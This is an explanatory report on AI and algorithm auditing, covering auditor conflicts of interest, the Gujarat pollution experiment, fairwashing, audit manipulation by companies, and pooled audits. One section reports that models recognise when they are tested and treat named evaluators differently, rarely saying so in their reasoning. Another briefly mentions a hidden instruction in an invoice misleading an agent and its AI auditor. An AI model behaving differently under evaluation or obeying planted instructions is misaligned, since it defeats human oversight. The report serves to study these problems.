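| Shared funders | The people who fund the auditor may own part of the company | A donor to an evaluation charity has invested in an AI developer |
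| Shared technology | The auditor's AI tools may miss the same faults as the company's | METR analysed the records of OpenAI's agents with an OpenAI model |

Refusing payment removes only the first of these. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage. Before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, METR (2026) assessed it under an unpaid agreement. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this at the top of the page.

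### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how auditors' fees and selection affect their reports comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Raji and colleagues draw on this experiment to argue for paying auditors from a common pool.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke the certificate of a firm that filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

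Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 for the new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
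2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

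Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. They could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges measured:

False compliance = share of readings that auditors reported within the limit − share that backchecks found within the limit

Under the old system, the backchecks found 55.7% of readings within the legal limit, but auditors reported about 84.5%, overstating compliance by 28.8 percentage points. Under the new system, they overstated it by about 5.4 points, roughly 80% less.

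The auditors' numbers also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported airborne particle levels between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, compared with 19% in the backchecks. Under the new system the figures were 39% and 14%, so some false reporting continued.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new system. This suggests that the result came from the incentives changing firms' behaviour, not from more honest firms signing up. About three in ten plants filed no report in a typical year, but the share was similar in both groups, and adjusting for the missing reports barely changed the results.

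Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The regulator was already punishing violations heavily, and had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together. The new auditors differed from the old ones in who chose them, who paid them, how much they earned and whether anyone checked their work. The experiment cannot show which of these changes mattered, so it does not prove that pooled fees make auditors honest.

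Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without backchecks, an auditor could take both the higher pay and a bribe. Without random assignment, plants would still choose their auditors, so a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with backchecks. If the fee were below the cost of the work, randomly assigned auditors would have a reason to skip the work. This argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The only evidence on a single part concerns pay for accuracy, which seems to have improved reporting further in the second year, though this comparison was not randomised.

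### From factories to algorithms

Bias audits of hiring tools most closely resemble the old Gujarat system because the employer or the software company usually picks and pays the audit firm. A second auditor could also repeat the work cheaply by recalculating the impact ratio from the same records.

False reports are harder to detect in audits of frontier AI. Pollution readings have an accepted method and a legal limit, so a large gap between two readings taken days apart suggests that one of them is wrong. Two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, so a backcheck that reached a different conclusion would not show that the original auditor had lied.

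The supply of auditors also differs. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the Gujarat plants. If only three organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and all three want to be invited back, choosing among them at random changes little.

The Gujarat auditors also seem to have invented readings, but an algorithm auditor is more likely to please a client by asking a narrow question or describing a fault mildly. Repeating the algorithm auditor's measurements would not reveal either practice.

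DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no sign that financial auditors who earned more from a distressed American company were less willing to warn that it might fail. They argued that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain from pleasing a client. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between the companies may have hidden an effect. But it suggests that payment by the client does most damage where nobody is likely to discover a bad audit, as in much of algorithm auditing, where outsiders rarely get the data they would need to check.

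Duflo and colleagues cite other researchers who think the problem is more fundamental than incentives, arguing that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat result shows that better incentives can achieve a lot, but those auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons. An evaluator who spends months among a company's staff has far more opportunity to start seeing things their way.

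### The pymetrics audit

The company pymetrics sold software that screened job applicants by how they played a set of games. It paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit the software, and *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) reports the results. The auditors examined the source code, which an outsider could not have done. They mainly tested whether the company had correctly implemented its check against the four-fifths rule, and concluded that it had.

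The two sides tried to protect the auditors with a contract that let the researchers publish their findings, favourable or not, and let the company withhold its confidential information. A right to publish stops a client from suppressing unfavourable findings.

The client can still influence what the auditors examine. Critics pointed out that software can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still be poor at identifying who would do the job well. An audit that checks only compliance with the rule would not reveal this. Pymetrics employees also co-wrote the paper, which made it harder for readers to separate the auditors' judgement from the company's.

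### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, tried to standardise such protections in AEF-1, published on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances, and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. It includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The Forum counts work by METR, Transluce and SecureBio among the standard's early uses.

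*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) challenged the Forum's independence at the end of November. The post traces links between AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve member organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust an environmental inspector with similar ties to BP and Shell.

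The post applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. By this standard, a conflict matters even if it never changes a finding. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that former employees have sold theirs, but argues that the structure still damages public trust.

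People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. In December, Bak-Coleman argued in a second post that the standard has serious gaps.

| Gap in AEF-1 | Bak-Coleman's example | Practice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The checklist asks whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not about recent jobs or job offers | An evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks about a job there | The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months |
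| The company under evaluation may not control the evaluator, but the standard does not expressly forbid control by a competitor | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI | American heart associations let panel members with ties to a competing product join the discussion, but not vote on recommendations it affects |

The examples vary in strength. METR disclosed the job talks in its own report, so readers could learn of them even though the checklist did not cover them. The Goodfire case shows that a competitor invested in an evaluator, but not that the competitor has any control over it. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it.

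AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts might also cover a job offer. But an evaluator could answer every specific question in the checklist truthfully without mentioning such an offer. Adding a question about the past four years and any current job talks would take very little effort.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access, and that it lets their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These problems are harder to fix. Disclosing the hope of being invited back does not remove it, and many evaluators would need new funding if they refused money from AI companies and from everyone who had grown rich by investing in them.

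None of this shows that a Forum member changed a finding, and METR has published several findings that Anthropic would not have chosen. In its September letter, the Forum acknowledges that its conditions are incomplete and that far more work is needed. The letter also says that no frontier AI company should own or govern embedded evaluators, which closes one of the gaps because it would rule out control by a competitor. It does not specifically mention recent jobs or job offers.

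### Auditors that share the company's technology

When an audit relies on AI, an auditor with no conflicts of interest can still overlook what the company overlooked. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol for auditing AI agents that grades independence from 0 to 3 on three axes.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the two sides share | What protects the evidence |
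|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, safeguards and tools | Nothing; it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting | The AI provider keeps the logs, so the agent cannot alter them |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service; the model comes from another developer | An outside witness holds a fingerprint of the signed records, so later changes show |
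| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor | No AI components, and the auditor can repeat key checks without the auditee | Secure hardware also attests which software produced the records |

An audit's overall grade is its lowest grade on any axis. If a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the company's own model on the agent's own account of its actions, the audit scores 3, 0 and 0, so its overall grade is 0. A company that will not say which technology it uses can score no more than 1 on the second axis.

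The second axis is the newest idea here, and it matters because the company's agent and the auditor's AI may share weaknesses if they use the same model. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes were unrelated, the auditor would catch 90% of the faults the agent missed. But with a shared model, a hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice, for example, might mislead both the agent that processes the invoice and the auditor's AI.

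Let γ be the probability that both miss a fault for a shared reason, and q the probability that either one misses it when there is no shared reason. Each side's miss rate, p, is then:

p = γ + (1 − γ)q

The probability that both miss the fault is:

Both miss = γ + (1 − γ)q²

And the share of the agent's missed faults that the auditor catches is:

Catch rate = 1 − (both miss ÷ p)

Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that if the agent and the auditor use the same model, 90% of each side's misses have a shared cause. If each side misses 10% of faults (p = 0.10), a shared cause makes both miss 9% of faults (γ = 0.09), and each side independently misses about 1.1% of the rest (q ≈ 0.011). Both sides therefore miss about 9.0% of all faults, and the auditor catches only 9.9% of those the agent missed. They also assume that an outside firm paid by the company it audits reports 90% of what it catches, so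 8.9% of the faults the agent missed reach the report.

If the firm switched to another developer's model, the figure would rise to 45.8% but not to 90%, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes. In one study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much independent information as two.

Hiring more auditors does not solve the problem if they all use the company's model. In this calculation, they would all miss the same 9% of all faults, however many were hired. An internal team with different technology and well-protected records would report 51.6% of the missed faults, even if it reported only 60% of what it caught. That is almost six times as many as the outside firm using the company's model would report.

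These figures follow from assumptions and do not measure real auditors. The sizes of the effects changed a great deal when Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the assumptions. The 46% figure for mistakes shared by models from different developers comes from the study of AI judges, and those judges were rating text, not carrying out audits.

The assumption that a paid outsider reports 90% of what it catches also looks optimistic given the Gujarat results. Under the old system there, 44.3% of readings exceeded the limit, but auditors reported that only about 15.5% did, roughly a third of the true number. If auditors of AI agents were no better, the 45.8% would fall to about 18%. The comparison is rough, because some Gujarat auditors had probably not taken the measurements at all, but it suggests that auditors with independent technology still need independent funding.

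An auditor can take no payment from a company and still depend on it for the audit, as METR did in its unpaid investigation at OpenAI, which relied on the company's model and records. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat a check that a person repeats by hand as independent of the AI's technology. The mistakes that METR's researchers caught themselves are therefore better evidence of careful work than a second reading by the same model would have been.

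Current rules mostly do not address these differences. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that Local Law 144 and the ISO standard for bodies that certify AI management systems both define auditor independence only by who controls the auditor.

### Comparing the remedies

Each proposed remedy deals with some kinds of dependence and leaves others in place.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
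| Pooled fees | Dependence on one client's money | The company may still choose the auditor |
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Little choice if few auditors are qualified |
| Cooling-off periods | The influence of recent or expected jobs | Fewer experts are available |
| Rotation | Loyalty that grows over many years | The next auditor may also want to please the client |
| Backchecks | False reporting, whatever the motive | Narrow questions, and matters on which honest auditors disagree |
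| Different AI models | Mistakes that come from a shared model | Mistakes that most models make |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* is one of two proposals to pool the money. Frontier AI companies would contribute to a common fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withholding a fee. But the Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, so the companies could still act together against an evaluator they all disliked, unless someone else decided how to spend the fund.

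The Federation of American Scientists would give that decision to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. This combines two parts of the Gujarat system. But the fee would be opt-in, so a company that expected a bad report could decline to join, and one that had received a bad report might leave. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the audit for something companies want, such as government contracts.

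The Gujarat experiment gives a reason to be sceptical of rotation. Plants there already had to change audit firms after three years, and auditors had to renew their certificates every two, yet false reports were common. Rotation may do more where auditors and clients have long relationships, since the Gujarat auditors spent only a few days a year at each plant. American lawmakers considered compulsory rotation for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported it, but Congress left it out of the law it passed in 2002.

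Cooling-off periods are easier to justify, though a long one would exclude some of the best evaluators, many of whom used to work for developers. The heart associations' rule is a useful compromise because it would let a former employee explain how the company's systems work but have someone without that history write the conclusions.

Backchecks apply most widely, because they make a false report risky whether the auditor wants a fee, a job or another invitation. They require a result that someone else can reproduce. For frontier models, a second team could rerun a random sample of the tests or reread a sample of the agents' records, even if it could not repeat the whole assessment. The company should not know in advance which parts the team will check.

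### Testing the parts separately

A trial could separate the effects of the changes that Duflo and colleagues had to introduce together. Bias audits of hiring tools would suit it best, because a second team can recalculate the results. A regulator would randomly vary three things: whether the employer or a lottery chose the auditor, whether the employer or a common fund paid, and whether the auditor was told to expect backchecks. The fee would be the same in all eight combinations, so that higher pay could not explain any improvement, as it might in Gujarat.

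After the auditors filed their reports, an independent team would recheck every one. The main outcome would be the share of tools that passed when they should have failed. The team would also count tools that failed when they should have passed, because an auditor who feared backchecks might become too strict.

If one of the changes reduced false passes from 29% to 15%, the trial would need about 280 audits, or 35 for each combination, to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction at the usual 5% significance level. Each audit would count towards all three comparisons. Testing Duflo and colleagues' claim that the parts depend on one another would take about four times as many audits, if the combined effect were of similar size.

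The shared-technology problem needs a different test. A study of access that used planted faults could include one by having some auditors work with the auditee's AI model and others with a different model. The study would replace Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumed figures with measured ones, but it would show little about the effect of fees, because the auditors would have no real client to please. To test that effect, the regulator would have to require real companies to take part, since those with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

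## Whether an auditor can detect manipulated evidence

An honest, well-paid auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company supplies the evidence or can recognise the auditor's queries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scams. It then ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found, which made the library look cleaner without a systematic effort to stop scams.

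Researchers use the term fairwashing for deception that makes an unfair system appear fair. The term comes from *Fairwashing* (2019), which concerned misleading explanations of a model's decisions, but it now also covers false answers and selective data. A discrepancy does not prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Meta has given academics data with mistakes that undermined published research, and an auditor might be unable to tell an error from deliberate manipulation.

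### How few answers a company has to change

Suppose again that a hiring tool selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, and that the criterion allows a gap of up to 0.05. If the company knows which 400 applications come from the auditor, it can pass by changing ten answers, so that 50 women succeed. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues prove the general rule:

Answers to change ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

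An audit that includes few members of a minority is especially easy to fool. With only 20 women in the test, one changed answer could be enough.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that an auditor cannot detect such changes from the answers alone, because a fair tool could have given the same ones. For the same reason, Goyal and colleagues could not spot substituted answers from a model's decisions alone.

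### Limits that hold even for a skilled auditor

Some companies offer auditors an explanation of a model instead of the model itself. A bank might keep its lending model secret and give the auditor a simple decision tree that reproduces most of the model's decisions. In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues prove that such an explanation can hide some unfairness even if nobody tampers with it.

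The proof covers yes-or-no decisions about two groups, and excludes explanations that exaggerate the gap, since a company would have no reason to offer one. Let G be the lending model's demographic parity gap. Let T be the share of the bank's approvals that the tree also approves, and F the share of the bank's refusals that the tree approves. If T and F are the same for both groups, then:

Hidden part of the gap = G × (1 + F − T)

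If G is 0.10, T is 0.9 and F is 0.1, the tree shows a gap of 0.08, which is 0.02 less than G. A smaller gap in the explanation therefore doesn't prove dishonesty. Any further shortfall has to come from differences in T or F between the groups. For example, the tree might approve many of the women the bank refused but few of the men it refused.

Shamsabadi and colleagues built a detector on this result. The auditor collects data and decisions from people who suspect bias, runs the same data through the tree, and compares how closely the tree's outputs match the bank's decisions in each group. A difference between groups above a chosen threshold suggests manipulation.

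They tested the detector against a simulated company that knew how it worked. The company's model had a gap of 0.214 between groups on data about reoffending. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could present an explanation with no gap and escape detection. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show undetected was 0.107, so it could still hide half the disparity. A lower threshold would let the company hide less but would wrongly flag honest companies more often, because their explanations also differ a little between groups.

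In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that manipulated explanations also worked for people and models they had not been designed for, which makes them hard to detect in practice.

A company can also answer truthfully during the audit and switch models afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the company declares its type of model in advance. It may later replace the model with another of that type, as long as the new one gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. They calculate how far apart the gaps of two such models could be. For a type of model flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the result is:

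Possible range of the gap = 2 − (a + b)

Here a and b are the shares of each group's possible inputs that the auditor has queried. The gap can run from −1 to 1, depending on which group the model favours, so the widest possible range is 2. An auditor who queries 10% of each group's inputs narrows the range only to 1.8.

The formula depends on how many inputs the auditor queries in each group, but not on which ones, so no method of choosing queries can do better than picking that many at random from each group. A random sample can measure the gap on the day of the audit, but it cannot rule out a switch the next day.

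Real models are often less flexible than this. In experiments with four types of model and three datasets, the most accurate versions were mostly easy to audit. But a company could usually choose a version that was much harder to audit and lose less than 1% in accuracy. The experiments did not include large language models or measure how often companies do this. The researchers conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or some form of proof from the company.

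### Checking answers against prior knowledge

An auditor who already knows what good answers look like can test whether the company's answers are plausible. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, describe a method that a regulator could use on a social network's moderation system:

1. The regulator collects posts, labels each one as acceptable or not, and keeps the labels secret.
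2. It sends the posts to the platform and records the decisions.
3. It calculates the gap between groups of users.
4. It counts how often the decisions contradict its own labels. If there are more contradictions than a good, honest model would produce, the platform may have altered its answers.

The regulator has to keep its labels secret because a platform that knew them could always find answers that looked both fair and honest. A public test dataset therefore offers no protection. The method also fails if the labels show no gap between the groups, because a platform that changes its answers to remove such a gap then also moves them closer to the labels.

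In simulated audits with photographs and US census data, platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 removed the platform's room to cheat in one of the four cases shown, where the task was to decide whether someone in a photograph was smiling. Good models rarely get that wrong, so altered answers stand out. In harder tasks, altered answers look like ordinary mistakes, so the method may be weakest for decisions such as hiring, where even experts disagree about the right answer.

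### Comparing two imperfect sources

The auditor can also compare what the company tells auditors with what it tells everyone else. Researchers did this during the 2024 European elections and found discrepancies between TikTok's official data service and its public site. The 2023 paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues turns this into a statistical test:

1. The auditor queries the interface that the company provides for audits, and calculates the impact ratio.
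2. It collects a second set of decisions from a source the company cannot tailor to the auditor, such as the service that ordinary users see.
3. It matches the two sets as well as it can. If only one records gender, for instance, the auditor might guess gender from first names in the other.
4. It counts the mismatches and compares them with the number that matching errors alone would produce.
5. It gives separate verdicts on whether the system is unfair and whether the company manipulated the audit.

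If the matching is wrong 6% of the time, an honest company would produce about six mismatches in 100 comparisons, so the auditor needs to find clearly more than six to suspect manipulation. The estimate of the error rate must not come from the company, which could exaggerate it to hide manipulation.

The researchers tried this on a model that predicted high incomes and had an impact ratio of 0.24 for women. To reach the 0.80 threshold, the simulated company changed about 32% of the unfavourable answers for women. The auditor guessed gender from names with 94.2% accuracy, and 127 cross-checks in a total budget of 750 queries caught the manipulation 70% of the time. About 340 cross-checks caught it every time, but left fewer queries for measuring the disparity. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the paper's formula implies that 127 cross-checks should almost always catch the manipulation.

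A second source of evidence helps an auditor detect manipulation only if the company treats the auditor like any other user when providing it. Auditors can use ordinary accounts and vary their internet connections, though the company might still recognise them.

### Hiding the auditor's questions

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose hiding from the company which of its answers the auditor checks. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases, and the company answers them all. It also supplies a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so that it cannot change them later. The auditor then looks up a random selection using private information retrieval, a technique that hides which entries someone has read.

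To cheat reliably, the company has to alter answers throughout the large set. The auditor also includes some cases whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from using the public service. The chance of catching the company is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here m is the number of altered answers, n the total number of answers, k the number of known cases, and q the chance that the company fails to recognise a known case.

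In one simulation, a company hid half of a racial gap in predictions of reoffending. With 50 known cases, hiding the questions raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90%. For a hate-speech model in which the smaller language group made up 8% of the data, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

A hidden lookup took little computing time, about 0.03 seconds in a 128-megabyte database and 3.6 seconds in an 8-gigabyte one. But the company still knows the full set of cases and can adjust its answers across the whole set. If those cases do not resemble the people the system judges in practice, passing the audit is weak evidence of how it treats them.

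### Cryptographic proofs

A company could instead prove mathematically that it ran the audit on the right model. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret information they used. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, apply this to training and auditing a model:

1. The company publishes cryptographic fingerprints of its training data and the model's weights. Any later change to either would no longer match.
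2. It proves that it obtained those weights by training a model of a stated design on that data.
3. It runs the audit calculation, such as the gap between two groups, and proves that the result is correct.
4. It includes the fingerprint of the weights in this proof, so it cannot train one model and audit another.

The auditor learns the result and the model's design, but not the weights or the data. To show that customers receive the same model, the company would also have to prove that the answers they receive came from those weights.

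The proof does not protect against tampered training data, and it cannot show that the test data were representative. A company could correctly calculate a gap of zero among applicants who are very different from its real ones.

The main barrier for large models is the amount of computation required. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still considered such proofs too computationally demanding for language models with tens of billions of parameters. A June survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), describes efforts to extend proofs of training beyond toy examples, and in October *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposed a more efficient method for language models. Secure hardware can already attest that a particular model was run on a particular test, but the auditor has to trust the hardware manufacturer.

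*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes editing a trained model from the subtler manipulation of training many models and presenting the one that looks best. An auditor with the code and training data can find the edits, but retraining the chosen model would reproduce it without revealing the others. Even a practical proof of honest training would not reveal them, since the company may have trained every candidate honestly. A partial remedy is for the company to register its plan for choosing a model in advance, so that the auditor can check the code and data against it.

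### Models that react to the examiner

The model can also distort a test without any deception by the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. During one test, which the evaluators admitted was "somewhat clumsy", the model said it would prefer honesty about what was happening.

In a study Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues examined whether models also react to the person asking. They gave Claude 280 user identities through email addresses and short notes in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The identities fell into four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

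The researchers used four tasks, with 100 items per identity in each. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, or respond to a request that might be harmful. Compared with ordinary users, the well-known AI people had these average effects:

| What the researchers measured | Average change |
|---|---|
| Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said | 1.4 percentage points lower |
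| Its estimated chance of solving a hard problem | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Its grade for an answer, out of 10 | 0.11 lower |
| How often it reasoned before responding to a borderline request | 10 percentage points higher |

The invented colleagues affected confidence and grades in the same direction but less strongly, so an employer's name alone seems to matter a little. Claude refused borderline requests about equally often for well-known AI people and ordinary users, but it treated some individuals very differently. It treated requests from Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, as suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often than average, and requests from the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often.

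Some of the largest individual differences may be due to chance, but the general pattern is not limited to Claude. In 22 of 24 models from six families, Askell's name lowered confidence, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. However, a full repeat with another model, GLM-5.2, found no significant differences in suspicion towards individuals.

An auditor who read the models' reasoning would rarely detect the problem. In the main experiment, Claude's visible reasoning referred to recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials and to being in a test in 1.5%.

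The average effects are too small to overturn most audit findings, but individual effects could matter in a safety test. If a model treats a well-known evaluator as more trustworthy than a stranger, the evaluator may overestimate how readily the model helps strangers with dangerous requests. If the model treats the evaluator as less trustworthy, the evaluator may underestimate it.

Auditors can check whether a model treats them differently by sending it the same requests under their own names and several ordinary ones. If the model refuses about half the requests, an auditor would need roughly 800 under each identity to have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-percentage-point difference in refusal rates. Using only invented names could miss special treatment of real people.

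### What an audit report should state

An auditor can seldom rule out manipulation, but can tell readers how well the audit guarded against it.

| Matter | What to state |
|---|---|
| Source of the evidence | Which data the company supplied or selected, and which the auditor collected |
| Secrecy of the test | Whether the company could recognise the auditor's queries or knew the expected answers |
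| Identity of the model | Which version the auditor tested, and what shows that customers receive it |
| Cross-checks | How many comparisons the auditor made, how many mismatches it found, and how many it expected from an honest company |
| Test cases | How they differ from the people or requests the system normally handles |
| Identity of the examiner | Which names and organisations the model could see, and whether other names gave different results |

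The audit report should also give the chance that the checks would have caught a manipulation large enough to change the verdict. Suppose the auditor of the hiring tool had independently known 20 of the 400 answers, and the company could not tell which. The auditor could report no sign of manipulation, but should add that a company that changed ten answers would have had about a 60% chance of escaping detection. To reduce that chance to 5%, the auditor would need to know more than 100 of the answers.

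## When pooling several auditors' results improves accuracy

An auditor with a small query budget can only roughly measure a gap between groups. Several auditors can do better by pooling, or combining their query results into one estimate. These auditors all collect the same kind of evidence, unlike specialists who each examine a different part of a system. Pooling can greatly reduce random error, but the result may be misleading if the auditors combine their numbers incorrectly or one of them lies.

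### Three ways to use the same queries

*Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* by de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024) works out the mathematics. It imagines m auditors who query the same system, such as a bank's lending model. Each studies one attribute with two possible values and has R queries. One might compare men with women, for example, and another might compare married and unmarried people. They have three options:

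- *Work alone:* each auditor uses only their own queries.
- *Share afterwards:* the auditors choose their queries separately, then give each other the queries and answers.
- *Plan jointly:* they agree in advance how many queries to send about each combination of attributes, and share the answers.

Pooling results helps because one query can serve several auditors. A bank's decision on an application from a married woman of 40 is evidence about how the bank treats sex, marital status and age, whichever auditor sent the application.

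Suppose there are five auditors with 100 queries each (m = 5, R = 100), every attribute divides the population evenly, and the model approves half of all applications. An auditor who works alone has 50 queries per group, so the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10

The other four auditors' 400 queries include about 200 from each of those groups. After sharing, the auditor has 250 per group:

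√(0.25/250 + 0.25/250) ≈ 0.045

The 95% confidence interval narrows from about ±0.20 to about ±0.09 without any extra queries to the bank. One auditor who tests five attributes in turn can get the same benefit by reusing the answers instead of sending new queries for each attribute.

Sharing also makes each auditor's choice of queries less important. Suppose one group makes up 10% of the population. An auditor working alone who picks 100 people at random gets about ten from that group and a standard error of 0.17, while one who picks 50 from each group gets 0.10. When five auditors share, the standard errors fall to about 0.075 and 0.058. De Vos and colleagues prove that the difference between the two methods disappears as the number of auditors grows.

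These calculations assume that the attributes are unrelated. In practice, an auditor who studies age might query extra young people, who are less likely to be married. The auditor who studies marital status would then receive an unrepresentative sample and have to give those answers less weight.

### Why joint planning can make the results worse

Joint planning can work less well than sharing results afterwards if auditors take the natural approach of dividing the population into every combination of attributes and sending each subgroup the same number of queries. With m attributes there are 2^m subgroups, so five auditors with one attribute each have 32. If they have 500 queries in total, each subgroup gets about 16, even one that contains a third of the population.

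To estimate the approval rate for women, say, the auditors combine the rates of all the subgroups of women according to their size. The uncertainty of the result is:

Variance of a group's rate = sum over its subgroups of w² × r(1 − r) / n

Here w is the subgroup's share of the group, r is its approval rate and n is the number of queries it received. A subgroup with a large share and few queries adds a lot of uncertainty.

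The table shows the results when each attribute divides the population 80 to 20 instead of evenly. The other assumptions are unchanged, and auditors who do not plan jointly send half their queries to each of their own two groups.

| Auditors | Subgroups | Standard error alone | Sharing afterwards | Planning jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.074 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
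| 5 | 32 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.104 |

With eight auditors, each subgroup receives about three queries, and the auditors would do better not to cooperate at all.

De Vos and colleagues prove that the error from this kind of planning eventually grows without limit as more auditors join, as long as one subgroup always holds at least 1/(2m) of the population, which is 10% for five auditors. The condition held for every combination of attributes they checked in three datasets, but it can fail. If the attributes are independent and evenly split, each subgroup holds 1/2^m of the population. With three attributes that is one eighth, below the required one sixth, and the condition also fails for any larger number of attributes. Querying each subgroup equally then matches the subgroups' shares of the population, so joint planning does no harm. In the first example,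 it gives the same standard error as sharing afterwards, 0.045.

The problem therefore comes from sending each subgroup the same number of queries, not from planning itself. Auditors could send more queries to larger subgroups. The best plan, which did very well in the tests, would also send more to subgroups whose answers vary more. But auditors would have to know how much the answers vary before they start, which is almost the same as knowing the result.

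Equal numbers may still make sense if the auditors want to know how the system treats a small subgroup, such as older Black women. They would need far more queries, though, because the standard error of an approval rate based on 16 answers is about 0.125. De Vos and colleagues leave this kind of audit to future work.

### Tests on three datasets

The researchers tested the three options on about 5.9 million American records on public health insurance, 6,172 on reoffending and 1,000 German records on credit risk. They treated the recorded outcomes as the outputs of an imaginary system, and repeated each experiment 300 times.

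With two auditors, cooperation reduced the average error by 17.4% to 24.6%, and it made little difference whether they planned together or shared their results afterwards. In theory, doubling the number of queries in both groups would reduce the error by 29%, so the auditors got most of the possible benefit.

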